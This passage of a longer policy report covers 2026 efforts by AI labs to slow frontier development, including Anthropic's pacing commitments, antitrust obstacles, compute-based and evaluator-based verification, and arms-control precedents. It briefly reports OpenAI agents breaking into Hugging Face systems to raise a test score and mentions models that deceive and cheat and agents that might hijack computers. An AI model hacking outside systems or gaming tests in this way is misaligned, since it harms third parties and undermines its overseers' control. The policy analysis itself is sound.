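Anthropic had released its own plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before any other company had one. The policy tied safeguards to what a model could do. For example, if a model became able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stronger protections ready or pause training. This promise was more demanding than OpenAI's because it did not depend on rivals' progress. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its board could amend the policy.

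In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The revised policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it relies more on published reports about risk. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's later argument that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a better way to decide what to do next. This argument is serious, but it was just as true in 2023. The promise was easier to make then because models were further from the dangerous capabilities that would have triggered a pause. A member of the reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had predicted much the same retreat.

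In June 2026 Anthropic wrote, in another passage that Felstead quotes, that it would "expect" to slow down or pause for a while, provided its leading competitors verifiably did the same. Its earlier commitment depended on the danger of its own models, whereas this offer depends on its rivals' behaviour and on a way of checking it that did not yet exist. The condition is reasonable given what happened in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead notes that no laboratory did so, because none could be confident that the others would follow. If every leading company made Anthropic's offer and could check the others, they could all stop at once.

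In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said that the offer was not a genuine call to slow down and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The wording left room for this suspicion, since a company that only "expects" to pause can change its mind without breaking a promise.

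### The July 2026 statement

A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. Because competitive pressure stops each company and country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" more exactly as controlling when AIs above a given capability level appear, either in one country or worldwide.

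The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, by then head of AI safety at Google. By 19 September the number of signatures had risen to 1,386. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, added that the plan "works only if it is done internationally".

None of them promised to slow down. They signed as individuals and addressed their request to a government. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists objections that followed within a day or so, including that the signatories were naive about China and that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. The statement by Leo Gao of OpenAI that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" partly answers the last objection. But John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, signed and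 also wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. Companies could do that design work without falling behind their rivals, so competition is a poor reason to delay it.

The subject became urgent after an accident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt. OpenAI had not promised to pause after such an event. The breach may have changed AI developers' minds more than ten years of principles did, much as Three Mile Island changed the minds of nuclear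 operators.

### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic temporarily changed its own pace around the start of September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been speeding up AI research since roughly that summer, and the Hugging Face breach showed what a group of misaligned agents might attempt. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause because nobody knew what to do with the extra time, and that year's models were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 models could deceive and cheat, which gave researchers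 something to study, and he thought that even a year or two of extra time could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives resident outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
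- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

When the essay appeared, the only binding commitment was Anthropic's promise to accept embedded evaluators. The company had agreed to let outsiders observe it, but had not thereby agreed to slow down. Amodei treated this commitment as the basis for the rest, because no company can trust a limit that it cannot check.

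*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that OpenAI soon announced that it, too, wanted to slow development to strengthen safety. On 29 September Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". That day Elon Musk, Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Musk had warned in 2017 that competitors would crush a company that did not race. Neither the accord nor OpenAI's announcement committed anyone to a particular speed.

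*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider assess it too, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, but President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Amodei stressed that the accord was only "a start".

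The accord therefore extended a weaker version of Amodei's first step to his main American competitors. It was weaker because an outside auditor who visits can see less than an evaluator who stays. Still, these competitors had accepted no common scrutiny in September 2025, and a year later they had endorsed some. The accord set no conditions under which any developer would slow down.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

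Anthropic then acted alone. On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel to the September essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January (central passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision.

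Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wanted the law to require everyone to wait longer, initially 60 to 90 days.

He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) put the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, using a model from the AI Futures Project, the AI forecasting group where Lifland works. Lifland thought this was a slight underestimate.

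Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. Six weeks is roughly the head start that Anthropic gives its competitors on one training run. But its researchers kept working in the meantime, so the company could make up much of the lost time later. This is a problem for voluntary restraint, since a company can lose real ground to its competitors while barely delaying the arrival of dangerous AI.

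The waiting periods would do more, if developers kept to them throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimated that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day wait. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock concluded that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he had hoped for in September. Their figures support Lifland's but do not independently confirm them, because both sets come from the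 same AI Futures Project model. Lifland's medians also come from very wide distributions.

The work done during a delay also matters. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Six weeks of work that made the next model much harder to steal could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing. Outsiders will find that benefit harder to measure than a date.

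### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

The obvious remedy is for all the companies to wait together, but agreeing to do so might break US antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause looks like one of these, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

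A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it did weigh benefits and harms. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good. Felstead allows that judges might be more receptive to arguments about catastrophic risks from AI. But a company that relied on such an argument and lost could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue it even if the federal government did not.

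The legal risk depends on how the companies design a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers learn of the failure, stop work on similar models, and resume once someone has found a way to make them safe. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect the others to stop. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with one shared auditor fall in between, since one company's failed test would still hold up another company's product. Duties to notify, submit to checks and pay penalties for cheating would make companies keep to a pause, but they are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an unlawful agreement.

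This worry is no longer hypothetical. In September 2026, within days of Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). They claim that the four developers coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying customers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The claim looks difficult to prove from public statements alone, because several companies can each say they want to slow down without having agreed to. Still, the suit shows company lawyers the kind of legal challenge a real agreement could face.

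Antitrust law may already be limiting more ordinary cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated the safety of each other's models, but only those already released to the public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an argument that antitrust concerns may discourage companies from sharing unreleased models, whose dangers matter most in a race.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that developers asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The administration called this "moat-digging", implying that established companies want protection from newcomers. Some senators were more sympathetic and had tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew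 Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and permission to agree on limits. The two requests are consistent if the exemption is only meant to last until Congress passes a law, but a broad exemption with no end date would justify Ferguson's suspicion.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous opinions from a panel of antitrust experts and found almost no support for an exemption written by Congress. Many preferred a smaller remedy, in which the authorities would explain what they would allow, for instance by telling companies in advance whether they would challenge a particular plan. One panellist recalled that other industries had often used safety as a cover for standards that kept competitors out. Felstead preferred a statute requiring every developer to stop at specified danger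 levels, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but he thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon.

Besides antitrust law, another obstacle is that investors have paid for rapid growth. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Basu also reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose by about 8% on the morning it announced the training delay. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or they may have judged that six weeks would cost the company very little, so the rise is weak evidence of how they would react to a year-long delay.

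Developers' promises also don't bind rivals who haven't joined them, and no Chinese company signed the White House accord. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the American companies paused, they would lose that lead within a year or so. Lifland thinks a purely American slowdown cannot be long enough, because making superintelligence very safe would take many years.

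### Should companies set the pace at all?

Critics object that the companies have too much at stake to judge how fast they should go. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Lifland accepts that officials with the power to block a model would sometimes judge badly, but thinks this would still be better than trusting companies to weigh the risks in the public interest. One member of the Chamber of Commerce panel wanted regulation in advance for the same reason. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

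Other critics accept that Amodei is sincere but think that Anthropic is offering far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the driver needs to stop. He first took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 km/h after reading about the 14-day wait.

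The main defence is what Amodei calls the Race to the Top. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company that succeeds makes its competitors more careful, because they copy its published safety methods and compete with it for staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says after a few such messages, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

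Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds this appealing but notes that some candidates may praise a practice only because they want the job. Mowshowitz thinks the larger problem is that Anthropic is also competing to build superintelligence, which draws its rivals into that race. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field as well as having more influence over the others. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but the record can't settle the question because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

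Amodei does not want companies to set the pace permanently. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period and wider powers to control the pace of frontier development. As Mowshowitz quotes him, he would let individual states go further, and complying with the law would not protect companies from lawsuits. Defenders can reasonably argue that voluntary steps are better than nothing until a law passes, and that they give legislators a working example. Unlike the Asilomar principles, these steps also require Anthropic to give something up.

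Lifland and Amodei still disagree about what companies should do in the meantime. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He added that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Anthropic alone would decide whether that condition had been met, as OpenAI alone would under its charter.

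## What would each model have to verify, and can it be verified?

In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if its leading competitors verifiably did the same, and an army might well set a similar condition for giving up autonomous weapons. Inspectors verifying a weapons ban would have to establish whether a person or a machine chose the target of an attack. For an agreement to slow the race to AGI, they would need to know how fast a company's AI is improving, or at least how much computing power the company uses to improve it.

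### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

A small attack drone carries a camera, a processor, a radio and an explosive charge. The processor helps fly the drone, and on some models it can also follow a vehicle the pilot has marked, so the drone still hits it if the radio link fails in the last few seconds. Software that selects the vehicle without the pilot may need no extra parts. An inspector who took the drone apart would learn what it could do with suitable software, but not whether the army has that software or uses it.

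Arms control agreements have usually relied on features that inspectors or satellites can see. The SALT II treaty of 1979, for example, required bombers that carried long-range cruise missiles to look different from similar aircraft that did not. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggested that states could regulate the physical features or observable behaviour of military AI systems. A drone with neither a radio receiver nor a cable to its operator can't have a remote pilot, so a ban on arming such drones would be fairly easy to check, though it would also cover drones that fly to a point someone chose in advance. Both armies in Ukraine use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which lets the pilot keep control despite jamming, but finding such a link shows only that somebody could have been in control.

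Inspectors would learn more from reading the software, but few armies would allow it, because an enemy who obtained the code could work out what the weapon fails to recognise. Inspectors would also need to know that thousands of drones in the field run the version they had read. Matthew Mittelsteadt's *AI Verification* (2021) therefore combines inspections with continuous verification between them, using mechanisms that reveal tampering.

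The characterisation the expert group adopted in September 2026 depends on what a weapon can do. Inspectors would not need to know how an army uses a drone, but they would have to show that a drone *lacks* an ability. If a drone counts as capable because new software could make it so, the term covers many armed drones with cameras. If only the installed software counts, someone has to inspect it.

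### A record of every attack

Two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed a way around this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). They wanted states to prove that a person had controlled each attack, whatever the weapon could have done by itself. In outline, the scheme works as follows:

1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw, which commands the operator gave and who was responsible.
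2. The army keeps the record secret but calculates a hash from it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. The army sends the code to the treaty's organisation, which stores it with the time.
4. If the organisation later investigates that attack, the army shows inspectors the record. They calculate the code again and compare it with the stored one.

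Inspectors would need to open only a small share of the records. Suppose an army records every attack, and one in a hundred lacks a human decision. A random sample of 300 records would include at least one such attack about 95% of the time, even if the army had carried out a million. The army would never have to reveal its software, and most of its videos would stay secret.

The scheme could also make "meaningful human control" more concrete. A record of an operator approving 20 targets in a minute is evidence that the operator had about three seconds for each. Negotiators who can't agree on a definition might still agree that three seconds is too little time to approve an attack on a building. The two-tier approach would allow a ship's gun to fire automatically at incoming missiles. For such a gun, the record would have to cover the limits on area, time and type of target that the crew set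 beforehand.

However, the records are useful only if inspectors can learn of an attack some other way, such as from wreckage, videos or witnesses. A government at war would also hesitate to show foreigners its recent sensor data. It could agree to open the records after a year or two, but this would do little to reassure an enemy during the war. The scheme also suits a rule about how armies use weapons better than a rule about what the weapons can do, because even perfect records would not show that the same drones can't attack without their operators.

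The September 2026 text offers little support for such a scheme because it leaves out the references to traceability that Brazil wanted to keep. Those references would have been a natural basis for requiring records.

### Chemical inspectors and landmine reports

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most thorough precedent for inspecting a banned class of weapon. Since 1997 its members have had to declare their stocks and factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check the declarations. The inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, finishing in July 2023 when the United States destroyed the last of its stock. They also visit ordinary chemical plants, because many industrial chemicals can be used to make weapons.

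Toxic chemicals pose a version of the drone problem, since a tank of one may be meant for making plastics or for killing people. The convention counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in types and amounts that suit that purpose. An inspector can compare a plant's declared output with its tanks, invoices and samples. Targeting software has no comparable quantity to check, because an army can copy one program onto any number of drones.

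Even these inspections have missed things. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which other countries removed and destroyed. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian government forces had kept using sarin and chlorine. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared, and six months later someone used a nerve agent of Soviet design in Salisbury, England. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country, but none ever has. From this record, inspectors seem good at confirming that a large declared stock has been destroyed and much worse at finding a small undeclared one.

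The landmine treaty has no inspection body. Its members report every year on their stocks, minefields and progress in clearing them, and they can ask one another for explanations. Campaigners do much of the checking and have published the *Landmine Monitor* since 1999. In 2011 Yemeni forces laid thousands of mines north-east of the capital, although Yemen belonged to the treaty. Journalists and human rights groups exposed this, and the government admitted the violation in 2013.

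Campaigners can shame governments for using landmines partly because a mine stays in the ground, where investigators can photograph it and often identify its maker. The remains of a drone could also reveal its maker and perhaps some of its software, but they often wouldn't show whether someone had approved the attack. That would make it harder to shame a government for using an autonomous weapon.

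### Does a ban need verification to be useful?

A ban can change what armies do even without inspectors. Military lawyers advise commanders on what the law allows, parliaments vote on budgets, and officials decide on export licences. In a country with a free press, a secret programme to build a forbidden weapon needs many engineers and soldiers to keep quiet. The landmine treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, mostly without foreign inspectors present.

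The Biological Weapons Convention is the standard counterexample. It has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped sponsor it, secretly broke it. Soviet leaders apparently thought the weapons were valuable and expected not to be caught. Many armies also see autonomous weapons as valuable, and a change of software would be easier to hide than a factory.

It is better to judge verification by whether a breach too small for inspectors to notice would bring much advantage than by whether they could catch every breach. A few autonomous drones among thousands of piloted ones would probably not decide a war, and large-scale use would leave a lot of evidence. This is a fairly good argument for a ban with weak verification. But an army with 100,000 piloted drones might be able to make them autonomous in weeks, faster than its neighbours could respond, whereas a country that had given up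 chemical weapons would need to rebuild factories and stocks. The neighbours might keep similar software ready as a precaution, and each side could see the other's precaution as preparation for cheating.

Verification therefore matters more for some purposes of a ban than for others. Reporting and stigma could do much to keep companies from openly selling autonomous weapons to police forces and warlords, one of the fears behind the 2015 letter, but they would do much less to reassure Poland that Russia was complying.

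### What outsiders can see of an AGI project

Inspectors of AI development would at least have large physical objects to look at. Companies train the most capable models on specialised chips, most of them made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines that print the finest features on these chips. New chips therefore pass through a few places where someone could count them.

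The data centres that house the chips are hard to conceal, because they need land, cooling and power. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed Elon Musk's xAI data centre in Memphis from the air with a thermal camera and found 33 gas turbines running, although the company had applied for a permit for 15. But a thermal image does not show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

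In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training, much like the hashes in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme. The developer would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints, and ask the developer to show which run they came from. They could repeat a small part of that run to test the answer. States would also track chip sales so that nobody could stockpile chips outside the system. The aim was to let a developer prove compliance without handing over its model or data.

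*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent ways to check such rules. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices that inspectors attach to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The methods overlap deliberately, so that if one fails, the others still work. Baker and colleagues thought that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale development with these methods. They warned that engineers had yet to build or properly test some of the devices, and that such a system needs safeguards against abuse by whoever runs it.

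### How quickly would a limit on training compute go out of date?

Most proposed treaty bans limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A modern AI chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

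Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If that rate continued, the chips needed for the same capability would fall quickly. Suppose also that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and that inspectors examine 100 chips at random from a national stock of a million:

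| When the run takes place | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Chance that the sample includes a chip from the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | 95% |
| One year later | 4,800 | 7 megawatts | 38% |
| Two years later | 800 | 1 megawatt | 8% |

After two years, inspectors would have to examine about 3,700 chips to restore the original 95% chance, which would be expensive but not unreasonable. The bigger problem is that the run would by then fit into a small data centre that nobody would notice from the air, and inspectors counting a million chips might miss its 800 chips. Baker and colleagues designed their system to oversee work that uses thousands of high-end chips, more than this run would need. The result depends on the rate of progress, though. With a threefold gain each year, the run would still need about 3,200 chips after two years.

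Even among developers who obeyed a fixed limit, capabilities would also keep improving. If they made their methods six times as efficient each year and always stopped at 10²⁶ operations, their models would improve as though their computing power had grown sixfold each year.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that this problem had arisen in practice. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations. They included some that had advanced the frontier. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. He also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the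 Hugging Face breach outside the scope of regulation.

Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish says the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. This makes the recommendation more credible, but if training efficiency improves sixfold each year, a tenfold cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress.

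The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute, because chips that nobody monitors might soon be enough for dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the largest may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guessed that even with the latest methods, matching one of Anthropic's strongest 2026 models would take about 10²⁶ operations.

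A limit on compute could slow the first developer to reach a new level of capability, since that developer usually needs the most compute, but still fail to stop others from reaching the same level a year or two later. Monitoring compute gives an agreement some time, but how much depends on the rate of progress, which the agreement does not control.

### Could a limit apply to something else?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 to measure the models more directly, using pretraining loss. This is a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would stay within a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough to pass it.

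Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two companies could stop at the same loss, and the one that then did more reinforcement learning could end up with a much more capable model. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, also reports Kaplan's point that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so nobody can compare the levels. An auditor could make them comparable by testing every model on the same text, but the limit would still not account for reinforcement learning.

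In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting what companies use their chips for. Each company would regularly disclose how it divides its computing power, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. In their illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing power for research to make AI more capable, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, such as safety. An agreement could then require companies to reduce the share used for capability research. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

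This proposal has an advantage over a limit on single training runs because it also covers the experiments in which researchers find more efficient methods. But the auditor would have to decide what counts as capabilities research. A company that trains a model to write better code is improving a product, but it may also be building a tool for its own AI researchers. Westover and Sheffield (2026) concede in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* that no classification can exactly match what ends up improving capabilities. They would rather count too much than too little, and they would largely ignore work that uses little computing power. Ignoring that work makes auditing easier, but it leaves out the moment when a researcher or an AI thinks of a better method.

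### Evaluators inside the company

Chips and power meters reveal little about methods, so someone would also have to watch the people and AI systems that develop those methods. For this reason, Amodei made resident evaluators the first step of his September plan. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks.

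The comparison is helpful, but it makes Anthropic's evaluators seem more powerful than they are. Bank supervisors work for the state, which can demand records and punish a bank that withholds them, whereas Anthropic's evaluators come at the company's invitation. Even legal powers don't guarantee effective oversight. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve later admitted that its staff had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they found.

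METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models, has come closest to trying out the role at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held some 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff, and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic showed it data on each stage of training, the test scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. METR called this access "unprecedented", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

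METR's access was still narrower than an employee's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, which most of Anthropic's staff could use. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Larsen and Dean's proposal would require every company to disclose this division of computing power.

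Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many tests, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it was much less sure of this.

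METR was confident, however, that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If METR is right, an inspector who had only counted Anthropic's chips and added up its training runs would have missed the acceleration. This is probably the best evidence so far that an agreement to slow AI development would need people inside the companies.

The assessment also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. METR's *Review of the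 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) went further, concluding from the public version of the assessment that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Early that month, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Outside scrutiny can't fully explain this statement, since Anthropic was already moving in that direction, but the filing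 came five days after METR published its findings.

Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have reasons to be gentle with it. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. To its credit, METR disclosed both facts itself. A permanent system would need stronger protections, such as a rule that companies can't choose or dismiss their own evaluators.

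### What should rivals be allowed to learn?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could "accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to tell readers which of them rested on redacted evidence. McCandlish admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

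The argument is self-serving but may still be right. A company that has found a much more efficient way to train models would speed up the whole race by publishing it, and Bostrom warned against this kind of openness in 2016. The 2013 race model points to a different danger: teams may take more risks once they know how capable their rivals are. METR withheld much of what could teach a competitor new methods, but it published an estimate of Anthropic's pace, which is closer to the information that is dangerous in the 2013 model. A competitor that reads that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast might cut its own safety tests to keep up. It might also support a slowdown, and later models of races suggest that such knowledge often helps. Nobody has yet shown which effect METR's report had.

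A monitor could reduce both risks by publishing less about each company's position. Companies that had agreed on a limit would need to know only that their rivals had stayed below it, not by how much or with what methods. This would suit the companies better than the public, who would have to trust the monitor even more than METR's readers did. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but he backed journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then examine the evidence behind METR's conclusions in private, without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

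## Can developers' pledges keep AI out of autonomous weapons?

Pledges have kept some AI developers out of some military projects, but they haven't kept AI out of autonomous weapons. Several leading developers have loosened their rules on military work since 2024. When Anthropic kept a limit on autonomous weapons in 2026, the US Defense Department turned to other suppliers and excluded Anthropic's products from its systems.

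### The pledges of 2018

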